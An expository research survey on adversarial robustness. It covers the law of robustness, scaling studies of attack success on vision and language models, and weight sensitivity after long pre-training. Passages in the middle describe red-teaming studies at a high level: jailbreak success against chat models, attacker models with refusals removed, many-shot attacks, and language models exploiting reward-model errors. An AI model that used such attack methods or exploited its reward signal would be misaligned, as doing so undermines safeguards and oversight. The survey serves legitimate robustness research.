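Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d features each and a family of functions with p parameters. They prove that, with high probability, any function in the family with a training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least

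(ε/σ) · √(n·d/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all functions in the family at once, so the choice of training method makes no difference. It has four main premises:

- The inputs are independent samples from a distribution with isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the inputs. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
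- The labels contain noise.
- The parameters have a bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The function fits the training data better than the noise level allows for an honest prediction.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so n·d is about 47 million. Ignoring the constants and the factor ε/σ, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 7 for a network with one million parameters and about 1 for a network with 47 million. The theorem's inputs have length about 1, so any function that outputs +1 at one input and −1 at another needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1 anyway. On these figures, the larger network could be nearly as smooth as any function that fits the data, but the smaller one could not. For a score of 1, the smaller network's smoothness could guarantee a margin of no more than 0.15.

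However, the omitted constants are large. In the version of the theorem that includes them, the bound is at least 100 times smaller for typical distributions. For MNIST, the bound is far below 1 and rules nothing out. The law therefore describes how the required number of parameters grows with the data, but it can't be used to calculate that number for a particular dataset.

The rate of growth is correct, because some functions achieve it. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump on each training input. Each bump is as high as the input's label and falls to zero before the next training input. Storing the positions and labels takes n·(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. With fewer parameters, one can compress each input to p/n numbers. The compressed inputs lie closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, by about the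 factor in the law. These functions are not useful classifiers, because they output zero on any new input far from all the training inputs.

### Why the law holds

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the function has to match all of them.

1. Choose one function f before seeing the data. Isoperimetry limits the chance that f(x) differs from its average by t or more to 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 784, L = 7 and c = 1, f differs from its average by 1 or more on at most 0.07% of inputs.
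2. The average of f is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so f rarely outputs one of the two labels. Leaving out constants, the chance is at most exp(−d/L²) per example. About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that f matches them all is at most about exp(−n·d/L²).
3. If the family contains N functions, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large (the "union bound"). A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about n·d/L².
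4. A family with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding every parameter to a fine grid hardly changes them. With 1,000 grid values per parameter, N is 1,000^p and log N is 6.9·p. So p must be at least about n·d/L², which is the law.

When the labels are partly predictable, Bubeck and Sellke use the label noise in place of the coin flips. They show that a function's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with that noise.

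The argument relies on counting functions, so it holds however a function was found. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, therefore does not avoid the law. Bubeck and Sellke prove that distillation improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. A weight that a convolutional network reuses at many positions in an image counts as one parameter.

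### Effective dimension

For images, the effective value of d is smaller than the number of pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values, perhaps something like a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. A function on such a surface has fewer independent directions in which to average out, so it can vary more without being steep. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the surface's own dimension replaces d for certain positively curved surfaces, and hope that this holds more widely. The size of the surface also matters, since a sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions.

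| Assumed dimension of MNIST | n·d | Bound with 1 million parameters | Bound with 47 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (all pixels) | 47 million | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 9 million | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.9 million | 0.95 | 0.14 |

For the range from 15 to 150, the law would require roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compare this with experiments by Aleksander Madry and others, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

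"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, may need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. The estimate assumes that the images have an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 values in each image. The paper also cites a much lower estimate of about 40 for this dimension. Multiplying 40 by the number of images gives a requirement of only about 560 million parameters, which some networks already met, so the law alone would not explain why those networks were not robust.

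### The premises in practice

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, but nobody has established it for photographs. A weaker property may be enough. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives the same rate when the probability of a large deviation shrinks exponentially with its size, which is slower than in a Gaussian, provided that the family of functions is rich enough. The paper also extends the law to functions with several outputs, such as multi-class classifiers.

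The theorem requires label noise because a small family of functions might otherwise happen to contain a smooth one that fits the data perfectly. The bound also depends on the amount of noise, through the factor ε/σ. For an interpolating network, ε equals σ², so this factor equals σ. With two classes, σ is 0.6 if 10% of the labels are flipped at random and 0.36 if 3.3% are. The bound is therefore very weak when labels are nearly clean. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that σ² might also represent the part of a problem that is hard to learn, but the theorem does not cover that interpretation.

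Without the limit on parameter size, a single parameter could serve as an index into a list of all smooth functions, and so be enough to fit any data. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that does this. For networks with two layers and piecewise-linear units, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves a bound that doesn't need the limit but is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Assuming the limit is harmless in practice, because a parameter stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, which keeps log N to at most about 11·p.

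Of the law's premises, interpolation is the easiest for a developer to avoid. If training stops once the error reaches the noise level, the law no longer applies, and a small network could in principle be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in which stopping early helped adversarially trained networks.

For a language model trained on each token about once, this premise fails. The model predicts each token before learning from it, so it can't have memorised the answer. The average loss during training therefore stays close to the loss on new text, which cannot fall below the noise level. That level is high because most sentences can continue in several ways. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) assert that current language models are deep in the interpolation regime, with enough capacity to reach almost zero training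 loss. But they did not measure this, and having the capacity to memorise the data does not mean that a model has done so.

The premises of independence and isoperimetry are also doubtful for such models. Successive tokens share most of their context, so the examples are not independent. Isoperimetry is hard to apply to text because the smallest possible change replaces a whole token. Noise and bounded weights are present, but the law needs all of its premises, so it does not show that language models need more parameters to be robust. Repeated training on a small dataset, as in some fine-tuning, could lead to interpolation again. But n would then be small compared with p, so the model would already have as many parameters as the law requires unless the effective dimension were very large.

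### When more parameters do not help

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and allow any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. Their bound is proportional to ε·√(n/p), without the factor √d. For MNIST with one million parameters, √(n/p) is 0.24, so the bound imposes no restriction. They conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. Their theorem leaves this possibility open but does not prove it, and the stricter law still holds for data with isoperimetry.

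They also prove a bound that does not involve p at all. Any function that fits the data below the noise level, however many parameters it has, needs a Lipschitz constant proportional to at least

ε · n^(1/d)

The reason is that n points in a d-dimensional ball typically lie within about n^(−1/d) of their neighbours. Noise gives some close neighbours different labels, and a function that reproduces those labels must be steep between them, however many parameters it has.

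For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 39 in three dimensions, 2.1 in fifteen and 1.01 in 784. The effect therefore matters only if the dimension is low or the dataset is enormous. The proven bound is weaker still, because its constants make it less than n^(1/d)/768.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a "curse of big data" and suggest using fewer examples or adding extra features to spread them out. Avoiding fitting the noise would be less wasteful. Discarding data can also be harmful. Another of their theorems shows that, for some distributions, the number of examples needed by a learner restricted to smooth functions grows exponentially with the dimension d. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and d = 15, the learner's expected squared error stays at least 0.25 above the noise level until it has about 540 million examples.

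### Margins of classifiers and errors under attack

The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place of a score function, while users of a classifier care about the distance from typical inputs to the decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues prove a version of the law for the average of that distance, which they call class stability. Suppose that a finite family of classifiers has log N of about p, and that one of them makes fewer errors on the training data than any member of the family can make on new data. Under isoperimetry, and when d is large, its average distance to the boundary is at most proportional to

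√(p/(n·d))

Ignoring constants, this is 0.15 for MNIST with one million parameters and 0.04 when p equals n. Ruling out wide margins at most inputs is a stronger conclusion than showing that the Lipschitz constant is large. Networks stored with finite precision form a finite family, so the theorem covers them too. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues bound only the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, and the true average margin can be larger than this ratio.

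They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training labels, then strengthened an attack on each image until the prediction changed. The average distance an image had to move before this happened grew with width. This is the direction the theorem predicts, but the experiment does not test the theorem's formula, which also predicts how the distance depends on the number of examples and their dimension. The distance also does not measure correctness. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and no attack could change the prediction of a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

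More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, examine how the law relates to errors under attack on new data, and show that an interpolating function can seem robust on its training data but do badly on new data. If an attacker can move inputs by a distance ρ, the squared error on the training data under attack is at most (L·ρ)². On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. With L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and the noise level of 0.36 from the example above, the error is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.36 on new data. Smoothness widens the gap here because it keeps predictions under attack close to the training labels, including the noisy ones the function has memorised.

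More and colleagues use such gaps to derive the same n^(1/d) rate as Wu and colleagues. They also derive a different bound for functions with low error under attack, which levels off as n grows if ρ is fixed. But Wu and colleagues' theorem also covers those functions, so the Lipschitz constant must still keep growing. More and colleagues' results apply only to squared error and do not involve the number of parameters, and their paper reports no experiments.

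### A claim about in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a more optimistic claim about models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It does not involve interpolation. They study a single layer of linear attention that solves regression tasks, and an adversary who shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. Their upper bound on the added error contains the term

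ρ · √(d/m)

where m is the size of an attention head, the part of the layer that compares tokens. If this is right, the largest tolerable shift grows at least as fast as √m.

The proof does not establish the role of m. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model performs ridge regression, which shrinks estimated weights towards zero, and that its sensitivity to the task is close to 1 when the prompt contains many examples. Neither result depends on m. The factor √(d/m) comes from additional "scaling assumptions". If every optimally trained model computes the same ridge regression, a larger head should not make the model more robust.

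In their synthetic tests, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m^0.45. They also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping some of the labels in the prompt's examples and recording the largest share they could flip while accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 44% for the 0.5-billion version of Qwen2.5-Instruct to 59% for the 3-billion version. With four examples, however, it was slightly lower for the 7-billion version than for the 3-billion one (57% against 60%). A model that is still accurate when most labels are wrong is probably relying on what it learned in training, so these scores may measure how little it learns from the prompt.

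### A necessary size

The law of robustness is a lower bound, so it can show that a network is too small but not that it is large enough. If 46 million of a network's 47 million parameters are zero, it can compute the same steep function as a network with one million. Whether the extra parameters make the function smoother depends on training.

There is no general theoretical result on whether training a network with enough parameters produces a smooth fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite work by Simone Bombari, Shayan Kiyani and Marco Mondelli on two simplified kinds of network. In the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights barely move during training, enough parameters produce a smooth fit. In the random features model, where only the last layer is trained, adding parameters does not ensure smoothness.

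## Measured robustness as models grow

The law of robustness does not determine whether larger networks are more robust in practice, so this has to be measured. Some studies find that attacks succeed less often on larger models, some find no trend, and some find that attacks succeed more often. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure robustness and in whether developers trained the models to resist attacks.

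### Four measures of robustness

The attack success rate is usually the share of inputs that a model handles correctly before an attack but not after it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, because errors on those might reflect a lack of capability rather than robustness.

The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A labels 60% of images correctly without an attack and 48% under attack, while model B labels 95% and 66.5% correctly. B has the higher robust accuracy, but A has the lower attack success rate (20% against 30%).

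A second measure is the size of the smallest perturbation an attack has found that makes the model fail. If an attack succeeds on an input with a perturbation of size 0.3, the model's margin on that input is at most 0.3, and a better attack might show that it is smaller. A certified radius is a lower bound on the margin, with a proof that no smaller perturbation can succeed. One such radius is the score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant. If the certified radius for the same input is 0.1, the margin is between 0.1 and 0.3. Certificates for large networks tend to either require a lot of computation or be very loose, so studies of scaling mostly rely on attacks.

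The fourth measure is how many attempts or how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. It is useful for text, where the size of a change is hard to define. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports both the success rate and the average number of editing steps before an attack succeeds.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

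A static test gives every model the same altered inputs, while an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that defeat one particular model. The two can rank models differently. Suppose every attempt on model A has a 2% chance of success, whatever the input, while attempts on model B always succeed on one input in ten and never on the others. With one attempt per input, A fails on about 2% of inputs and B on 10%, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually defeat A on almost every input and B on still only 10%.

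| Attempts per input | Attack success on A | Attack success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

A static test resembles the first row and so favours A, but a persistent attacker would much prefer to face it. Tamber and colleagues allow up to 512 steps per attack, with 256 candidate texts at each step, and show that models can seem more robust than they are when the attacker has a smaller budget.

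The type of test also affects whether robustness appears to grow with capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues score each language model's capability on twelve general benchmarks, then calculate how closely the ranking by capability matches the ranking by robustness. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. They used 26 chat models for language, and for vision they compared accuracy on ImageNet with robustness.

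| Test | Correlation of robustness with capability |
|---|---|
| Language: questions selected because earlier models got them wrong | 0.82 |
| Language: standard questions with altered wording | 0.66 |
| Language: the same, with stronger alterations | 0.46 |
| Language: prompts written by people to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Language: such prompts generated by another model | −0.43 |
| Language: such prompts found with gradients | −0.28 |
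| Vision: natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| Vision: pixel changes computed with gradients | −0.42 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that static tests mostly measure general capability, while dynamic attacks measure something else. In the second row, for instance, the correlation is hardly higher than the 0.62 they found for unaltered questions of the same kinds.

But the three sets of prompts designed to overcome refusals were also prepared in advance, using other models, so adaptation cannot explain the whole difference between the language results. The tasks also differ. A more capable model is more likely to know the right answer to an altered question, but greater capability does not by itself make it refuse a harmful request.

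### Larger and more accurate vision models

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found early evidence of a trade-off. The smallest perturbation that fooled a classifier shrank in proportion to the logarithm of its classification error, so each halving of the error reduced this margin by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues cite the study in support of their uncertainty principle and note that the trend did not depend on the attack.

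The comparison is evidence that more accurate models had smaller margins, but not that larger models did. Architecture affected robustness more than size did, and among networks with similar architectures, deeper ones were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The overall trend therefore reflects differences between architectures, and enlarging a single architecture would not necessarily have reduced its margins.

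A later comparison found a trend in the opposite direction. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six broad ways, including colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. They then averaged the attack success rates and fitted a line:

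attack success (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

The line gives an attack success rate of 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters. The corresponding line for training data falls by only 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase. However, larger models usually had more data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered attack success by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5.

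The models differ in much more than size and data. The largest DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with the roughly 20% that the line gives for its size. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and many models trained on larger, less selected collections did worse. Among the DINOv2 models, which all have the same training data, larger ones were still more robust.

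Zimmerli and colleagues did not use the gradients of the models they tested, so their attacks did not search for each model's weakest direction. The 2018 comparison, by contrast, measured the smallest change a search could find that caused an error. Both trends could hold for the same models, because a network may handle most altered photographs better while still having a few directions in which a tiny change causes an error. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest testing whether their trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

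### Scaling adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far adversarial training can go when developers add parameters and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 5 to 100 million artificial images made by generative models. For data of a given quality, they fitted the formula

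L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. Raising N shrinks the first term and raising D shrinks the second, but neither affects E. Better artificial images lower E and also make additional images more useful.

The fitted law helped them match the previous best result with 20% less training computation. Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached about 74% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks, compared with the previous record of 71%. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the same limit as in the earlier GoogLeNet example.

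The same formula predicts a ceiling near 90%, however much computation developers use. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. They estimate that 10³⁰ operations would occupy 25,000 modern processors for about 3,000 years.

They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled the network, and estimated from this small test that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to make the picture look like another class, and sometimes the picture then looks that way to people too. Part of the network's remaining error therefore comes from test images whose labels are no longer correct.

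This finding also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument based on the distances between images of different classes in the dataset. If an attack much smaller than those distances can change what people see, the true classes are closer together than those images are.

A year later, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, including Bartoldson, 2025) described robustness as still unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and tried to improve it with computation at inference time. Its results are at the end of this section.

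### Why extra dimensions may or may not help

One possible reason why size has no fixed effect is that larger networks have more room but may also represent more things. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, and the network represents it as a direction in its activations. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, then the value the network reads for feature j is

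aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Interference between features is usually small, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their interference adds up. In small networks built to have this interference, the attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched the best ones predicted from how the features were arranged. The share of attacks that also worked on other networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

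Widening a network could lower or raise the interference between its features, depending on how many features it adds. Random directions in m dimensions overlap by about 0.8/√m on average, so an attacker who can change each of M features by ε can cause total interference of up to about 0.8·M·ε/√m. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 80ε. With 400 dimensions, it falls to 40ε if the number of features stays the same, but rises to 160ε if the number of features also grows fourfold. These figures are only illustrative, because trained networks do not arrange their features at random. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that interference is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

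### Language models with and without training for robustness

Howe and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained each model to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. These classifiers had no safety training. They then used an adaptive attack to search for a short addition to each text that would change the model's classification.

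The effect of size depended on the task. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

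In the spam test, the smallest and largest Pythia models were almost equally accurate on ordinary emails, at 98% and 99%. Increasing size while capability on the task stayed nearly constant did not reliably produce a robustness margin.

Size helped more consistently in models trained for safety. Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5, which were trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that attack success fell steadily as the models grew. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each example of safety training. Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, and their robustness often carried over better to a new type of attack. However, they needed more computation overall, because each example takes more to process in a larger model.

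Growth seems to make models more vulnerable to at least one type of attack. Howe and colleagues cite work by Cem Anil and others in which attacks that supply many misleading examples were often more successful on larger models that accept longer prompts. A better ability to learn from prompts can also make a model more susceptible to such examples.

### Attack and defence budgets

Doubling the computation used for adversarial training helps a defender little if an attacker can cancel the improvement with a small amount of extra computation. Howe and colleagues therefore plotted the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must also double its own to keep the same success rate.

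In every model studied, the slope was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides increase their compute by the same factor. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used 16 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 4 times as much.

For the same amount of defence compute, attackers needed more compute against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolation depends on defenders continuing to enlarge their models. For a model of fixed size, attackers can still offset an increase in defence compute with a proportionally smaller increase in their own.

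The defender's and attacker's compute budgets are also hard to compare in practice. The defender runs adversarial training once, and it has to cover every future input, while the attacker spends compute on each input separately. An attacker who needs only one success may therefore be willing to use a lot of compute per attempt.

### The capability gap

In many attacks on chat models, the attacker tries to talk the model into breaking its rules, so the attacker's ability matters. The attacker can be another language model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests. The researchers first removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions.

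More capable models were better attackers, with average success rising almost linearly with their benchmark score. More capable targets were harder to attack. For most targets, the difference between the two capabilities predicted success well:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = k·[ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))] + b

Here s is the attack success rate, and a and t are the benchmark scores of the attacker and target as fractions. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches differences near 0 and 1, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The medians over the targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

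Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well a human attacker would do against future models, assuming a human score of 89.8%. Putting other target scores into the formula gives:

| Target's benchmark score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |

The fall in the right-hand column assumes that the attacker stays the same. If attackers' models improve as fast as the targets, the gap stays at zero and the predicted success rate stays at 31%. A model already in use would become easier to attack over time, even if its weights did not change, because attackers could switch to newer models. The capability gap therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target, so it is not a margin that a model has by itself.

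Four early Llama models were much more robust than the curve predicts for their capability. Panfilov and colleagues think unusually strict safety training may explain this, since the Llama 2 models also refused some harmless requests and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. Developers can evidently choose a larger robustness margin at a given capability, but doing so may make the model less useful.

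The fit does not establish that capability causes robustness. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have done more safety training, though they rarely publish how much. Panfilov and colleagues also say their finding agrees with that of Ren and colleagues, but they seem to have misread that result. Ren and colleagues count failed attacks, so a higher score means a safer model, and their negative correlations mean that more capable chat models resisted attacks slightly less well. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they need not agree, but together they do not support a general rule.

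The forecast covers only attacks that resemble human persuasion. It assumes the four attacks tested remain representative, and Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks shift the curve in the attacker's favour. The targets included frontier models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but none released in 2026, so this data does not test the predictions for systems well above human level.

### Search and reward models

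Search engines use dense retrieval models to find documents. These models turn a query and each document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors best match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 examples. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of queries and documents improved along a smooth power law as either models or datasets grew. Robustness to deliberate attacks also tended to improve, but it followed a precise pattern only with adversarial training.

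Ordinary search quality depended more on the number of parameters, and robustness more on the amount of data, so improving both takes large increases in parameters and data. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both by 10% over a 7-billion-parameter model would require 175 billion parameters and ten times as much data. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 87 million parameters.

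They also varied the training method while holding size and data constant, and found a trade-off frontier between search quality and robustness that many common methods fell short of. A method that adjusts the weight given to each goal during training made scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient, so some of the apparent trade-off came from poorly balanced training.

Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, so training searches for the reward model's mistakes, even if nobody intends an attack. A more capable language model would presumably find more of these mistakes, so a reward model that was robust enough for one generation of language models might fail for the next.

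Tamber and colleagues trained reward and retrieval models against several kinds of attack. Training against one kind often gave little protection against another. Combining several methods made the models more robust and also improved their performance on the ordinary task, so the original models were not on the trade-off frontier. Language models trained with the more robust reward models exploited scoring errors less and were better aligned.

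### Computation at the time of use

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. This improves performance on difficult tasks and can also improve robustness. McDonald and colleagues describe experiments in which Wojciech Zaremba and others told reasoning models to ignore text in a marked part of the prompt, then let attackers write that text. The success rate of several attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

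The benefit was much smaller for images. On a set of photographs altered to deceive image models, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the vision model o1-v, and still 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown.

McDonald and colleagues propose the explanation that reasoning can help a model follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image", but only if the model still represents the attacked input well enough to apply the instruction. Extra computation should therefore help most when the attacked input resembles something in the training data, and adversarial training is one way to create that resemblance.

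The test used three related models that take images and text as input. An attacker altered an image to make the model produce a particular sentence, with and without an explicit instruction to disregard text in the image. The attacker's loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that sentence, so a higher loss means greater robustness.

| Model | Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | Attacker's loss with the instruction |
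|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder and instruction training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The values are averages of only two runs after 300 attack steps, but the differences for the most robust model are large. The instruction helped only that model. In another test, repeating an instruction in the prompt, a crude way to use more computation, also made robust models harder to attack. Under weaker attacks, which leave the image closer to ordinary training data, the less robust models also benefited.

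In a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, longer reasoning likewise added little robustness until McDonald and colleagues gave the image encoder some adversarial training, after which it added much more. In one example, the original model misidentified a weevil in an altered photograph after reasoning that the insect's characteristic snout was absent. The model with the robust encoder detected the snout and referred to it 28 times.

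Longer reasoning thus seems to increase the robustness a model already has more than it replaces robustness training. Panfilov and colleagues cite studies in which attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computation to generate attacks or made more attempts, so a defender's longer reasoning has to be compared with the attacker's extra computation and attempts.

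## Sensitivity of the weights after longer training

The previous section covered attacks that change a model's input. This section covers changes that developers make to its weights after the main training run. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset, and quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Either can damage abilities the model already had. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 found more damage in models that had trained on more text, but later work attributes much of the extra damage to the way developers end the training run.

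### Weight sensitivity and curvature

For small changes, weight sensitivity (the performance lost to a weight change of given size) depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Near a minimum, the loss has the shape of a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. Moving the weights a distance s in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by h·s²/2. A random change spreads equally over all directions on average, so

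average rise in loss = (s²/2) · average curvature

The worst change of the same size points in the direction with the largest curvature, which researchers call the sharpness.

Take an invented network with two weights, at an earlier and a later point in its training:

| Checkpoint | Curvatures | Loss, undisturbed | Loss after a random change of size 0.1 | Loss after a random change of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
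| Earlier | 9 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| Later | 39 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The later checkpoint is better than the earlier one when the weights are unchanged, and still slightly better after a small change, but clearly worse after a larger one. A change of size 0.1 in its worst direction raises the loss by 0.195, about twice the average.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used three open models with public checkpoints from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The checkpoints ranged from 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B, 0.08 to 3.9 trillion for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.12 to 1.3 trillion for LLM360-Amber, which also has 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions or to answer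 questions about images, using the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that worked best on that task.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved throughout pre-training. But after fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH instruction dataset, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. The 3-trillion-token version did no better than one with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The name overstates the result, because the losses were a few percent and appeared only beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. When they fine-tuned the model on images, its score on image questions did not fall, but some of its language skills got worse. They saw no overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens.

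The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in both learning rate and amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The longest run of the 30-million-parameter model used about 4,300 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B's.

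They then added random noise of the same size to the weights of each small model. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise worsened its predictions on ordinary web text. At first, longer training still improved the noisy models' predictions, because the undisturbed model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Beyond some number of tokens, sensitivity grew faster and further training made the noisy models worse. This happened earlier when the noise was larger.

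Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. It moved the weights about equally far whatever the length of pre-training, so the extra damage came from greater sensitivity, not larger changes. With the learning rate tuned for each task, longer pre-training eventually worsened predictions on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. In two cases it also worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes only by making the model learn the new task less well.

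Curvature explains only part of this sensitivity. The formula above matched the measured loss for very small changes to the weights, but for larger changes the measured loss was well above the formula's prediction. This happened both with random noise and along the path from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Measuring curvature can therefore seriously underestimate the damage from fine-tuning.

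### Sensitivity in a linear network

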